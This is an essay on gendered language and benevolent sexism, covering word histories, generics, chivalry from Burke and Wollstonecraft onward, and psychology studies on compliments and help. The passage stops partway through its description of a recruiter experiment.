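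But words for men also acquire worse meanings. "Knave" once meant a boy and "villain" a farm labourer, so low rank seems to worsen a word's meaning whichever sex it describes. "Duchess" and "countess" haven't declined at all. Examples picked from dictionaries can show that decline is common among words for women. To show that it is more common than among words for men, someone would have to list words for both sexes in advance and trace the history of each one.

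### "Women are caring"

Suppose Maria remembers a colleague's birthday, and he thanks her by saying, "Women are so good at these things." He has given the credit to women in general rather than to Maria, and she will probably be expected to buy the birthday card next year.

"Women are caring" is a generic. Leslie, in *Generics*, defines generics as general claims about kinds that don't use a word such as "all" or "most". Her examples include "ducks lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People accept both sentences even though drakes don't lay eggs and most mosquitoes don't carry the virus. This is why counterexamples have so little effect on "women are caring". One cold-hearted woman refutes "all women are caring", and a survey could refute "most women are caring", but someone who believes the generic can acknowledge that woman and still believe it.

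Many philosophers and psychologists think that generics are also especially good at spreading stereotypes. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, reviews the evidence. It reports that people accept a generic even when fairly few members of a group fit it, and then expect most members to fit. It also discusses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's argument that a sentence like "women are submissive" suggests that they are so by nature and not because of their circumstances. In an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues (2012), adults and small children read a picture book about invented people called Zarpies. Those who read "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" were more likely than those who read "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees" to think that Zarpies inherit their habits.

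This comparison is imperfect because the two sentences differ in more than grammar, since one is about a whole group and the other about an individual. In *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, Saul questions whether generics deserve special blame. Neufeld and colleagues report her point that other sentences can have the same effect. For instance, if a friend says, "My new boss is a woman, and she's so caring," listeners will suspect that the friend sees a connection between being a woman and being caring, because "she" alone would have told them the boss's sex.

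Later experiments support Saul. Hoicka and colleagues (2021) compared "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" with "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Both sentences led people to expect the same of a new Zarpie, but neither made them think the habit was inborn. Noyes and Keil (2019) found that generics about biological traits encouraged belief in an inner nature, while generics about social or neutral traits did not reliably do so. People can also explain a generic by circumstances. For example, they may think girls play with dolls because shops put the dolls in the girls' section.

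So changing "women are caring" to "most women are caring" probably wouldn't do much to stop listeners generalising, but it would at least give them a claim they could check.

### "Chaste" and "ladylike"

Some words both describe and evaluate. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call them thick terms and contrast them with thin terms such as "good", which evaluate without describing much. For example, "chaste" describes a person's sexual conduct and "ladylike" describes quiet, well-mannered behaviour, and both words usually commend what they describe.

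In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen asks whether the evaluation in a word like "ladylike" is part of its meaning or something speakers convey by using it. When somebody says that Maria isn't ladylike, or asks whether she is, listeners still gather that women ought to be ladylike. If "Maria is ladylike" simply meant "she behaves in this way, and that is good", denying it should leave open whether such behaviour is good. Somebody could also say "She's very ladylike, and I wish she'd stop." This may surprise a listener, but it isn't a contradiction, as it would be if approval were part of the word's meaning.

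Väyrynen concludes that the evaluation normally comes from how a word is used rather than from what it means. Philosophers who disagree reply that the exasperated speaker is borrowing the word, as if in quotation marks, from people who do approve. Examples that both sides would read the same way are hard to find.

How far a reader can blame a word like "chaste" depends on whether approval is part of its meaning or comes from how people use it. If approval is part of the meaning, anyone who sincerely calls a woman chaste endorses a rule about women's sexual conduct. If it comes from use, a historian can write that Victorian parents wanted chaste daughters without endorsing that rule. Both sides can agree that "ladylike" refers to a standard for ladies, but they disagree about whether using the word also commits a speaker to approving of that standard.

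### The word "pretty"

"Pretty" comes from an Old English word that meant cunning or tricky. In the later Middle Ages it came to mean clever or skilful, then pleasing, and eventually good-looking in a modest way. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined one sense as "beautiful without grandeur or dignity". The word had changed from a criticism to faint praise, the opposite of the direction that Schulz described.

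Things called "pretty" tend to be small and decorative, while things called "handsome" tend to be large, solid or expensive. In *Semantics* (1974), the linguist Geoffrey Leech listed nouns that typically go with each word. His list for "pretty" included "girl", "woman", "flower", "garden" and "village", and his list for "handsome" included "man", "car", "overcoat" and "airliner". "Boy" was in both. Leech was illustrating a point, not reporting counts, but large collections of text support his lists where they concern people. In the British National Corpus, for example, "girl" is one of the most common nouns after "pretty", as "man" is after "handsome".

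The division between "pretty" for women and "handsome" for men has never been strict. Jane Austen introduced Emma Woodhouse as "handsome, clever, and rich", and a speaker today who calls a woman handsome probably means that she looks dignified. "Pretty boy" is usually an insult. These exceptions suggest that "pretty" describes a slight kind of good looks and "handsome" an imposing kind, and that people mostly assign the slight kind to women. A man who tells his wife she looks pretty may not have this distinction in mind.

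The word "pretty" is also hard to count because it can be an adverb meaning "fairly". For example, an office chat might contain the sentences "Maria looked pretty at the party," "Maria is pretty good at calculus" and "Kevin was pretty late." A simple count would give two uses near Maria and one near Kevin, but only the first describes someone's looks. The adverb is much more common in casual English, so it can easily make up most of the count.

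A program can discard "pretty" whenever an adjective or adverb follows. That rule removes "pretty good" and "pretty late", but it also removes "a pretty young engineer", which could mean an attractive young engineer or a fairly young one. Software that labels parts of speech uses the rest of the sentence to distinguish the two meanings, but it will sometimes make mistakes. Phrases such as "a pretty penny" and "not a pretty sight" must be handled separately.

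### Testing a compliment

The quickest check for bias is to swap the gender and see whether the phrase still sounds natural. "Our gorgeous new accountant" sounded like a joke when applied to Kevin, and "a gentleman doctor" sounds absurd. But the check also flags plain statements of fact, such as "She was the first woman to run the laboratory," and it can miss a biased compliment. "He's a good parent" and "she's a good parent" sound equally natural, yet in the research that Biernat and Danaher cite, people took them to describe different amounts of work.

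Readers of a reference or an appraisal can learn from what the writer left out, but only if they know what the occasion called for. If a birthday card doesn't mention Maria's engineering, that is no sign that the writer doubts her ability, because people don't expect a birthday card to assess her work.

Asking "compared with whom?" can reveal a hidden standard. If someone calls Anna a great negotiator and, when asked to name others as good, lists only women, they may be comparing her only with other women. A separate standard can still be fair. Biernat gives the example of judging seven-year-olds and college students differently, and calling a sprinter "the fastest woman in the world" doesn't belittle her.

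Finally, a reader can try to cancel the message by adding a denial. "Maria is a delight to have around, and she's the best engineer I've ever had" sounds natural, so the doubt about her engineering was an implicature. "Anna is smart for a girl, though girls are as smart as anyone" sounds confused because the second half denies what the first half relied on. This test helps identify how a message reached the listener, but it can't show that the speaker meant it, and the possibility of a denial doesn't help Maria if nobody actually added one.

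### Are the words themselves innocent?

One could object that it is wrong to blame words for how people use them. "Sweet", "lovely" and "pretty" are harmless in themselves, and a grandmother who calls her granddaughter all three has done nothing wrong. In Grice's theory, an implicature comes from the act of saying something and isn't part of what the words mean, which supports the objection.

Linguists who study sexism have largely accepted this. Sara Mills, in *Language and Sexism* (2008), distinguishes overt sexism, which readers can find in particular words, from indirect sexism, which works through presupposition, humour and point of view. Deborah Cameron had earlier pointed to a British newspaper report of a rape that treated the woman's husband, whom the attackers had injured, as the main victim. The report contained no offensive words, so removing such words would not have improved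 it. On this view, the objection is a good argument against lists of forbidden words, but a sentence can still be sexist without using any of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how a meaning that speakers at first only imply can become part of the language, as happened when "virus" came to cover computer programs. "Hussy", once an ordinary word for a housewife, must have changed in a similar way, as people used it with contempt until the contempt became part of its meaning.

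The concept of indirect sexism has a weakness, though. If a sentence can be sexist without containing a sexist word, a determined critic can find sexism almost anywhere, and the speaker has no obvious way to prove her wrong. A dispute over a single remark may be impossible to settle, but a pattern across many remarks can still be evidence of sexism.

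## Is chivalry courtesy or sexism?

A single polite act, like a single remark, can be hard to judge. A man who holds a door for a woman may simply be considerate, or he may believe that women need looking after, and an onlooker can't tell which from the act alone. Calling him "chivalrous" compliments him, but it also implies that women need protection.

### From knights to gentlemen

"Chivalry" comes from the Old French *chevalerie*, from *chevalier*, a horseman. Around 1300, English speakers used it for a body of mounted knights. It came to mean the qualities people expected of a knight, such as courage, loyalty to his lord and mercy to defeated opponents of his own rank. Preachers told knights to defend widows and orphans, but the code of chivalry mainly governed how fighting men treated each other.

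Twelfth-century poets gave women a larger part. In Chrétien de Troyes's *Lancelot, the Knight of the Cart*, Lancelot accepts public disgrace for the sake of Queen Guinevere. But the poem also describes a custom that made a woman's safety depend on rules between men. A knight who harmed a woman travelling alone lost his honour, but if she had an escort and he defeated the escort in combat, he could do as he liked with her.

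By the eighteenth century, people called polite attentions to women "gallantry". The Victorians revived chivalry as an ideal for gentlemen, and the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912 became its most famous example, because about three-quarters of the women on board survived and only a fifth of the men. The economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012) examined 18 shipwrecks and found that women generally had a worse chance of surviving than men, with the *Titanic* an exception. People seem to have admired chivalry more often than they practised it, although some men did die because of it.

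### Burke and Wollstonecraft

In October 1789 a crowd broke into the palace of Versailles and forced the French royal family to move to Paris. Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, had once seen Queen Marie Antoinette at Versailles. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he wrote that he would have expected ten thousand men to draw their swords if anyone even looked at her insultingly. The men had not done so, and he concluded that "the age of chivalry is gone".

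Burke thought that reverence restrained the strong. He wrote that it "made power gentle" and that without it "a queen is but a woman", with nothing to protect her from anyone stronger. But he praised "loyalty to rank and sex", so in defending respect for women he was also defending the social hierarchy.

Mary Wollstonecraft, who had replied to Burke within weeks, attacked gallantry in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). She argued that women are "systematically degraded by receiving the trivial attentions" that men think it manly to pay them, because men use these attentions to support their own superiority. She wrote that she could hardly keep from laughing when a man rushed to pick up a handkerchief or shut a door when the lady could have done it herself by taking a step or two. In her view, women who grew up with such treatment learned to please instead of think, like caged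 birds with nothing to do but preen. She wished that people would ignore the distinction of sex in society, "unless where love animates the behaviour".

Burke and Wollstonecraft could both have been right about the effects of politeness. It might make a husband less likely to bully his wife, and also make her less likely to ask why her money legally belonged to him, as it generally did in England in 1792. They disagreed more deeply about whether the inequality had to remain. If it did, gentle power was better than harsh power, but Wollstonecraft wanted women to have rights that didn't depend on anyone's gentleness.

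### The cage and the door

In the early 1970s Sharron Frontiero, a lieutenant in the US Air Force, applied for housing and medical benefits for her husband. A serviceman received these for his wife automatically, but a servicewoman had to prove that her husband depended on her for more than half of his support. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled in her favour by eight votes to one. Justice William Brennan, in an opinion that three other justices joined, wrote that Americans had long excused discrimination with a "romantic paternalism" that put women "not on a pedestal, but in a cage".

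Brennan quoted Justice Joseph Bradley's opinion from 1873, when the Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law. Bradley wrote that man is woman's "protector and defender" and that her "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" made her unfit for many occupations. The opinion is good evidence that people have used flattering beliefs about women to exclude them. It is weaker evidence against good manners, because a woman can decline an offer of help, unlike the ruling against Bradwell.

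The American philosopher Marilyn Frye observed in her essay "Oppression", in *The Politics of Reality* (1983), that men open doors for women whether or not it helps. A man loaded with parcels will struggle to reach the door before a woman whose hands are empty, yet he may not help with the laundry, where she would welcome it. Frye concluded that the gesture is symbolic and conveys that women are incapable, because it resembles what people do for those who can't manage by themselves.

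But servants also open doors for their employers, and nobody concludes that the employers are weak. Frye anticipated this objection and argued that men who imitate servants are mocking women, who do most of the actual serving. Her reply depends on how much of the serving women still do, so it applies better to some households than to others.

Frye also compared oppression to a birdcage. Someone who looks at only one wire can't see why the bird doesn't fly around it, and has to step back to see how the wires work together. For Frye, a man opening a door for a woman is one wire, so his good intentions don't answer her argument. Her argument is about a pattern, though, and does little to help a woman judge whether a particular man is being kind.

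### Does he help her because she is a woman?

An article in The Conversation makes the modern case against chivalry. It objects to men being excessively courteous to women simply because they are women. Its examples include carrying heavy objects, pulling out chairs and paying on dates. The case relies on three claims: men offer this help because of a woman's sex, the help implies that she is less able, and men withdraw it from women who don't conform. The article does not object to individual acts of kindness.

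A man who holds the door for whoever is behind him is not being sexist in doing so. An onlooker could tell whether he does this only by seeing how he acts when the next person is a man. On average, the other person's sex does seem to matter. *The "True" Romantic* (Viki, Abrams and Hutchison, 2003) cites studies in which women were more likely than men to get help from male strangers.

Viki and his co-authors distinguished ordinary politeness from what they called paternalistic chivalry, which is considerate to women but restricts what they may do. They gave 142 students at the University of Kent, 88 of them women, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and 16 new statements about dating. They dropped six of the new statements, including those about opening doors, pulling out chairs and paying on the first date, because these overlapped too much with benevolent sexism. Most of the remaining ten set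 restrictions on women, such as the rule that a woman shouldn't kiss a man first.

Students with higher benevolent sexism scores agreed more with these restrictions, even after the researchers allowed for hostile sexism and the student's sex (standardised coefficient 0.36, where 0 means no link). Hostile sexism was not significantly linked to agreement, and women agreed with the restrictions about as much as men did.

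The finding can't show that men who open doors also want to restrict women, because it is about beliefs and the final scale included almost nothing about courtesy. The six dropped statements are more suggestive, since the students who believed that a good man opens doors for a woman also tended to believe that men should cherish and protect women. But someone can open doors without thinking that men in particular have a duty to do it.

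Paying for dinner is harder to classify. A man may pay because he earns more or because he invited the woman, and "whoever invites pays" sounds like a rule that ignores sex. But another of the statements was that it is up to a man to ask a woman out. If both people accept that too, the man always pays and the woman always waits to be invited.

### Does the help imply that she can't manage?

Men have more upper-body strength on average, so a man who offers to lift a woman's heavy suitcase onto a train need not believe anything false about women. But sex is a poor guide to who needs help, since the woman may be a rower and the man behind her may be eighty. Whether someone is struggling is a better guide, and asking before taking hold of the suitcase lets its owner refuse.

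The implication is stronger when she could learn to do the task herself. Shnabel, Bar-Anan and colleagues (2015), in *Help to Perpetuate Traditional Gender Roles*, distinguish help that solves a problem for someone from help that enables them to solve it. For example, a man whose neighbour can't work her new satnav could show her how to enter an address, or he could type it in for her, in which case she will need his help again the next time.

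In four studies with 1,315 people in Israel and Hungary, Shnabel's team tested whether benevolent sexism is linked to the first kind of help. They began by describing everyday situations, such as a woman having trouble parking. Men estimated how likely they were to let her manage alone, explain how to steer into the space, or park the car for her. Women estimated how likely they were to ask a man for each kind of help. Men higher in benevolent sexism said they were more likely to take over, and women higher in it said they were more likely to ask a man to do so, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.35. The lowest correlation, among Hungarian men, narrowly missed statistical significance.

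In a second study, some participants memorised benevolently sexist sentences and others memorised neutral ones, such as "Tea is healthier than coffee." Men who had memorised the sexist sentences put the odds of taking over a woman's task at 0.64 on average, against 0.48 for the other men. (Odds of 0.5 mean one chance in three.) Among women, the odds of asking a man to take over were 0.50 for those who had memorised the sexist sentences and 0.40 for the others. The sentences had no such effect when both people were the same sex. These results are fragile, because the key statistical tests were no longer significant when the researchers restored all the participants they had excluded for inattention or suspicion.

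The remaining studies measured behaviour. In one, 217 Hungarian women took a difficult logic test and could ask a fictitious online partner, called either Péter or Adrienn, for a hint or the answer. Women higher in benevolent sexism asked for more answers when the partner was Péter, but not when it was Adrienn. In the other, 198 Israeli men decided whether to give a struggling student hints or answers. On average, they gave almost the same number of answers to women as to men (1.89 and 1.82 out of a possible four). But men higher in benevolent sexism gave more answers to women and fewer to men, apparently because they assumed that a woman wanted the answer.

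Shnabel and colleagues acknowledge that the effect among the Hungarian women was small. In the studies of everyday situations, they also counted leaving someone alone as respecting her independence, though a woman stuck across two parking spaces might not see it that way. Still, their distinction is useful for judging help. It doesn't apply to the suitcase, because the difficulty is its weight, which an explanation can't change.

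Help can also create expectations about men. In *Benevolent Ideology and Women's Economic Decision-Making*, Silvestre, Sarlet and colleagues (2016) asked 75 women students in Belgium to divide an imaginary €30 between themselves and each of 12 men in photographs. Women who endorsed benevolent sexism more strongly kept more for themselves. Each extra point on the benevolent sexism scale raised the odds of a less equal offer by 28.5%. The women also kept more when the man had a face that ten earlier judges had rated as looking more benevolently sexist.

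The researchers then had 48 women accept or reject men's offers to split money, knowing that if they refused, both sides would get nothing. With each extra point of benevolent sexism, the odds of accepting a very unequal offer fell by about 56%. Silvestre's team concluded that women who expect men to provide may punish those who don't. But all the partners were men, so women with high scores may have been just as likely to reject unequal offers from other women. The money was also hypothetical, and people may be less willing to turn down real euros.

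### Do women lose it if they don't conform?

Sojourner Truth, who had been born into slavery, gave a speech in Ohio in 1851. In a famous version of it, she answers a man who has claimed that women need help everywhere. "Nobody ever helps me into carriages, or over mud-puddles," she says, and asks whether she isn't a woman. Frances Gage published this version 12 years later, and an earlier report of the speech doesn't contain those words, so Truth may never have said them. The point is good whoever made it, because men who called women delicate seldom meant women who worked in the fields.

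Modern evidence for this claim is thinner. Glick and colleagues cite research in which sexist people felt affection for homemakers and hostility towards career women, but this doesn't show whom they would help. Kulich, de Lemus and Montañés (2020), in *The Impact of Sexism on Leadership in Female-Male Climbing Dyads*, came closer to measuring behaviour. In a climbing pair, the leader goes first and risks a longer fall, while a rope from above protects the second climber. Male climbers who read about possible female partners said they intended to lead more with women who held both hostile and benevolent sexist views than with feminists.

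Kulich and colleagues had predicted this because they expected men to see feminists as less eligible for protection. But a man who lets a feminist lead may simply assume that she wants to, and a climber who wants to lead would hardly feel that he had withdrawn a courtesy. A better test would be how men behave after a woman turns down their help. For example, if a man sulks because his date paid her half, his generosity was probably conditional.

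### Why do women like chivalrous men?

Psychologists have often assumed that women like benevolent sexism because they don't notice the harm in it. *Benevolent Sexism and Mate Preferences* (Gul and Kupfer, 2019) tested this in five studies with 233, 178, 114, 104 and 153 women. In three studies, women read profiles of men who agreed or disagreed with benevolent statements from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. In the other two, they read about one man who offered his coat, carried heavy boxes and opened doors, and another who did not.

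Women found the benevolent man more attractive in all five studies, even though in four they also thought him more patronising and undermining. Gul and Kupfer suggest that women see such a man as willing to protect, provide for and stay with them. In the first study, the preference held even among the more feminist women, who rated the benevolent man's attractiveness as a partner at 4.8 out of 7 and the other man's at 3.8. Less feminist women rated them at 5.5 and 3.2.

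The women's preference for benevolent opinions depended on the alternative. In the first study, the difference between the profiles accounted for about 24% of the variation in attractiveness ratings. In the two later studies that used profiles, Gul and Kupfer made it clear that both men wanted a serious relationship, and the figure fell to 3% and 4%. The benevolent man in the first study probably appealed to women partly because the other man sounded uninterested.

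Women's preference for benevolent actions was much stronger. In the last study of actions, the researchers also rewrote the other man's behaviour so that he seemed fair instead of unhelpful. For example, he had no reason to offer his jacket because the woman was wearing one too. Women still preferred the man who helped, and this time they did not find him significantly more patronising. This suggests that they objected more to the beliefs than to the actions.

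Gul and Kupfer also tested the protection racket, the idea that women accept benevolent sexism as a defence against hostile men. In their final study, women who thought the men around them were more hostile were no more attracted to the benevolent man than other women were. The researchers point out that women in real danger might answer differently. All five studies used imaginary men, and none followed couples over time to see whether a man who was chivalrous at first later wanted to make the decisions.

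### Why people seldom call it sexism

In *The Burden of Benevolent Sexism* (2005), Manuela Barreto and Naomi Ellemers found that people liked benevolent sexists more than hostile ones, and therefore considered them less sexist. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2018), Hopkins-Doyle, Sutton and colleagues extended this finding with seven studies, arguing that the warmth of benevolent sexism prevents people from seeing its effects.

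Researchers started with 248 posts from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where women report their experiences. Of these, 71% were about hostile sexism and only 3% were about benevolent sexism alone. But benevolent sexism wasn't rare. When the team asked 252 British women about the past year, those asked about benevolent treatment remembered more of it than other women remembered of hostile treatment, but they had complained about it less.

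The obvious explanation for fewer complaints about benevolent treatment is that it isn't as bad. The examples in another of the studies included a man who insists on paying for his girlfriend's meals and a man who calls women "bitches". A theory of hidden sexism isn't needed to explain why women would rather report the second man. Fewer complaints are therefore weak evidence that women have misunderstood something.

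The experiments on what people infer are more informative. In one, 296 Americans read about a man. Those who read that he went out of his way to hold heavy doors open for women, among other benevolent acts, thought him less likely to hold hostile views and more supportive of equality than those who read a neutral description. In another, 211 British adults read about a man who either liked or disliked women. They expected the man who liked women to be higher in benevolent sexism and lower in hostile sexism. Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues call this a misunderstanding, because the two attitudes tend to go together.

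Benevolent and hostile views of women do tend to go together, but the correlation is modest, so a man's benevolent views are weak evidence of whether he is hostile. It was also measured from questionnaire answers, so it doesn't show that men who hold doors are more likely to insult women. The participants were probably wrong to treat Mike's manners as evidence that he supported equality, but it would also be a mistake to treat them as evidence of hostility.

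Ordinary people and academics may also mean different things by "sexism". In an interview with PsyPost (2018), Gul said that ordinary people think of sexism as deliberately undermining women, while academics include anything that has bad effects on them. On the ordinary definition, a well-meaning man who takes over a woman's work isn't sexist, and people who say so haven't overlooked anything, though she would still be right to want her work back.

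### In defence of courtesy

Courtesy has benefits. A borrowed coat keeps somebody warm, and strangers who make way for each other have a more pleasant journey. A critic who treats every kindness from a man as an attempt to subordinate women will often misjudge him, and may discourage him from helping anyone. Many women also value these gestures, including some who want equal relationships. Gul and Kupfer argue that discouraging women from preferring courteous men may not always be desirable, since kind and committed partners tend to make people happier. Telling women that they are wrong about whom they like would also be an odd way to defend their independence.

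Burke's argument still has some force too. Where one person could easily hurt another, a rule that shames the stronger one for doing so is worth having. One of the statements Viki's team dropped was that a man should protect his date if other men harass her. Few people would want him to stand by, though they might hope a woman would also step in for a friend.

Most of these benefits don't depend on sex. People can hold doors for whoever comes next, give up seats to anyone who has trouble standing, and take turns paying for dinner. This is close to what Viki and colleagues call general politeness, and to what Wollstonecraft wanted. It would also extend kindness to men, who get less of it from strangers than women do.

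Courtship is the hardest case, because a gesture can show romantic interest only if it singles somebody out. A woman whose date lends his coat to everyone learns that he is generous, but not that he likes her. Wollstonecraft allowed for this by making an exception for love, and it doesn't require the man to be the one who offers the coat. Gul and Kupfer studied only women's reactions to men, so their results can't show whether men would find the same gestures as attractive in a woman.

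## What do such compliments do to the people who hear them?

The women in Gul and Kupfer's experiments preferred chivalrous men even when they found them patronising, so people can enjoy kindness that doesn't benefit them. To study the effects of compliments, psychologists give people compliments or ask them to remember some, then measure their mood, opinion of themselves or score on a test.

### Who gets which compliments

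In *Paying Compliments* (1988), the linguist Janet Holmes analysed nearly 500 compliments that people in New Zealand exchanged in daily life. She counted a remark as a compliment if it credited someone, usually the listener, for something that both speaker and listener valued. Women gave 68% of the compliments and received 74%, and over half of those they received were about their appearance. Only 9% of all the compliments were from one man to another. In *Don’t Bother Your Pretty Little Head* (2018), Kahalon, Shnabel and Becker cite a similar finding by Parisi and Wogan (2006) that women receive far more compliments on their looks than men do, while men are complimented mostly on their skills.

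Judging from Holmes's figures, about half of the compliments passed between women, so men are not the main source of this praise. A woman who compliments a colleague's haircut may only want to start a conversation. But in most experiments on the effects of compliments, a man gives the compliment.

Some remarks that boys think of as compliments are linked to sexist attitudes. In *The Dark Side of Boys' Compliments to Girls*, Rodríguez-Castro, Martínez-Román and Lameiras-Fernández (2025) analysed answers from 316 heterosexual Spanish boys aged 14 to 18 about how often they commented on girls' bodies. Boys who did so more often scored higher on hostile sexism (a correlation of 0.29) and benevolent sexism (0.47). They also felt more strongly that other people expected such comments from them (0.60). Younger boys scored higher on all of these measures, so age explains part of the pattern. Boys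 of all ages were largely willing to stop if a girl told them she disliked the comments, which suggests that many had misjudged how girls feel.

### What listeners infer

Someone who hears women praised only for their warmth may conclude that the speaker doubts their competence. Ramos, Barreto and colleagues tested this in *What Hostile and Benevolent Sexism Communicate about Men's and Women's Warmth and Competence*, which reports three studies in Portugal. The first had 93 participants from the general public, and the next two had 137 and 111 students. Each participant read a short text made of benevolent or hostile statements from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. The later studies also used texts that mixed the two. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how warm and how competent the text made women and men seem, and were not asked for their own opinions.

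In the second study, readers of the benevolent text thought it portrayed women as warmer than men (5.7 against 4.5), while readers of the hostile text thought it portrayed women as less warm (3.6 against 4.7). Both groups thought their text portrayed women as less competent than men (averages of 4.5 and 5.4), even though the benevolent text did not mention ability. Men and women interpreted the texts the same way.

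The first study found no significant difference in competence, which the researchers attributed to its small size. When they combined all three studies, the difference was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.94 standard deviations. None of the studies included a neutral text, so the benevolent text may not have created the impression. Participants may expect almost any old-fashioned text about the sexes to rank men as more competent.

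In the third study, Ramos and colleagues asked what the texts implied that women and men *should* be like. Participants again rated women as less competent than men (4.6 against 5.5). Readers of the hostile text also answered that women should be colder than men. This is odd, because a man who complains that women take offence and don't appreciate him probably doesn't want them to be colder. Participants may have rated the general tone of the text without paying much attention to the word "should".

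Six such statements in a row are also much blunter than anything a colleague is likely to say. Siy and Cheryan's studies were closer to ordinary conversation, since people heard a single flattering stereotype from someone they were dealing with. In *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (2013), women and US-born Asian Americans who heard one, such as "women are nurturing", felt worse and thought less of the speaker than people who heard none. They felt the speaker had lumped them together with the rest of their group. In *Prejudice Masquerading as Praise* (2016), women who heard a man express a positive stereotype were more likely to suspect that he held negative ones too.

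This is nearly the reverse of what Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues found. Their participants thought a man who held doors for women was less likely to be hostile to them. But those participants were reading about somebody else's encounter with a man doing favours, while Siy and Cheryan's were the targets of a remark about their whole group. A woman might therefore react better to "you're so good with people" than to "women are so good with people", even if the speaker holds the same belief.

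### "Honey" and "sweetie"

Terms of endearment don't describe anyone, so they can't contain a false claim about women. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Laura Hildebrand describes four studies of how people react to these terms outside close relationships.

Her team first asked men and women how they feel when people call them "honey", "sweetie" or "dear". Adult women felt more agitated and less competent than adult men did. Among younger people, mostly first-year college students, women and men didn't differ, perhaps because young people assume such words refer to their age. In the second study, women from advanced business classes had a mock job interview with a student interviewer, who used terms of endearment with only some of them. These terms made women who rejected benevolent sexism feel less positive, less warm and less competent, but didn't affect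 women who accepted it.

In the third study, participants read about Tim, a man in his forties. They thought he was more sexist, more in favour of inequality and less warm when he used these endearments with women. The fourth study suggests that their view of his beliefs had some basis, because both men and women who said they used such words more often also endorsed sexist and anti-egalitarian beliefs more.

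Local custom probably matters a lot here. In parts of northern England a bus driver may call every passenger "love", and a passenger who knows this has little reason to infer anything about how he sees women. Even with a link across many speakers between these words and views of women, plenty of egalitarian people could still say "dear" out of habit. The interview is the most useful of the four studies because the researchers controlled who heard the words, but it shows harm only to women who already disliked the attitude behind them.

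### A compliment before a maths test

The research on appearance compliments grew out of objectification theory, which Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts proposed in 1997. They argued that women grow up in a culture that judges them by their looks, and many learn to see their own bodies as an onlooker would, a habit psychologists call self-objectification. A woman monitoring how she looks has less attention left for anything else. In a 1998 experiment, Fredrickson's team asked students to try on either a swimsuit or a sweater in front of a mirror and then take a maths test. Women in swimsuits did worse than women in sweaters, but the swimsuit didn't lower men's scores. Hebl, King and Lin (2004) later found that men also did worse when they wore tight swimming briefs.

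Wearing a swimsuit in a laboratory is unpleasant, so Kahalon and colleagues asked whether a pleasant reminder of one's looks would have the same effect. They first measured self-objectification by asking participants to rank ten features of their bodies by importance. Five features, such as weight, concerned appearance, and the other five, such as health, did not. The more highly someone ranked the appearance features, the higher her score.

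In Study 1, 88 women at an Israeli university each wrote about a remembered compliment on their looks from a man who was not their partner, a remembered compliment on their competence from such a man, or a pleasant view they remembered. They then had 15 minutes to answer 19 difficult maths questions. In Study 2, 73 women and 75 men sent in a CV with a photograph. About a week later, each received feedback from a fictitious careers counsellor of the other sex. For about half of them, the feedback added that they looked "very presentable" and that good looks help in the job market. All the participants then had 30 minutes to take the same maths test.

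| Average number of correct answers, out of 19 | No compliment | Appearance compliment | Competence compliment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, women | 3.25 | 2.55 | 2.74 |
| Study 2, women | 12.50 | 10.90 | not tested |
| Study 2, men | 11.97 | 11.70 | not tested |

In Study 1, the overall difference between women who recalled an appearance compliment and those who recalled a view was not quite significant, but it depended on self-objectification. Among women who scored high on self-objectification, those who recalled a compliment got 1.85 fewer answers right, while women who scored low showed no significant difference. These results exclude seven participants whose scores had an unusually strong influence on the result. With all 95 women included, the role of self-objectification was still significant, though only narrowly.

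Study 1 is weak evidence that compliments on looks do more harm than compliments on ability. Among women of average self-objectification, those who had recalled a competence compliment scored 0.74 lower than those who had recalled a view, and those who had recalled an appearance compliment scored 0.78 lower. Neither difference was significant. The scores were also very low. If all 19 questions had five options, as the published example does, guessing every answer would get 3.8 right on average, which is more than any group averaged. Many women must have left questions blank, so the scores may partly reflect how fast they worked or how willing they were to guess.

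Study 2 is better, because everyone received the same compliment and had time to do the test. Women who received it got 1.60 fewer answers right, while men got only 0.27 fewer. Kahalon and colleagues concluded that the compliment impaired performance regardless of gender, since the difference between the two declines wasn't statistically significant. However, the significant effect in their analysis, a drop of 1.51 answers, appears to be the estimate for women alone, because they coded women as the baseline. Their estimate for men works out at a drop of about 0.1, which could easily be chance. The study is too small to show either that men suffer from such compliments or that women suffer more.

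The men's results affect how to explain the women's. Stereotype threat is a rival explanation to self-objectification. It is the idea that reminding women of their gender makes them worry about confirming the belief that women are bad at maths, and that this worry lowers their scores. Kahalon and colleagues thought this less likely, partly because men also did worse and nobody stereotypes men as bad at maths. That argument is much weaker if men's scores barely changed. There is other evidence against stereotype threat, though. In a preregistered study, where researchers commit to their predictions and analysis in advance, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested 2,064 Dutch secondary school students and found no sign that stereotype threat lowered girls' maths scores.

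Kahalon and colleagues didn't ask participants in either study whether the compliment made them think about their looks, because the question might have given away the purpose. In an earlier pilot study with 50 other women, those who recalled an appearance compliment were thinking about their looks more (2.7 on a five-point scale) than those who recalled a view (1.6). The main result of Study 1 was that the decline in maths performance depended on participants' level of self-objectification, but in Study 2 the decline was about the same at every level.

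In Study 2, the compliment raised mood by 0.44 on a five-point scale among women and men who scored high on self-objectification, but it did not improve mood among those who scored low. A compliment can therefore make someone feel better and still hurt their performance on the next test, and they would have no particular reason to connect the two.

### The helpful recruiter

Dardenne, Dumont and Bollier (2007), in *Insidious dangers of benevolent sexism*, tested remarks a woman might hear from an employer. A male recruiter gave women instructions, and they then took a test as if applying for a job. In the benevolent version, he told them they would be working with men, who knew that a woman might be hired and had agreed to give her time and help. In the hostile version, he said that women are easily upset and that feminists exaggerate.

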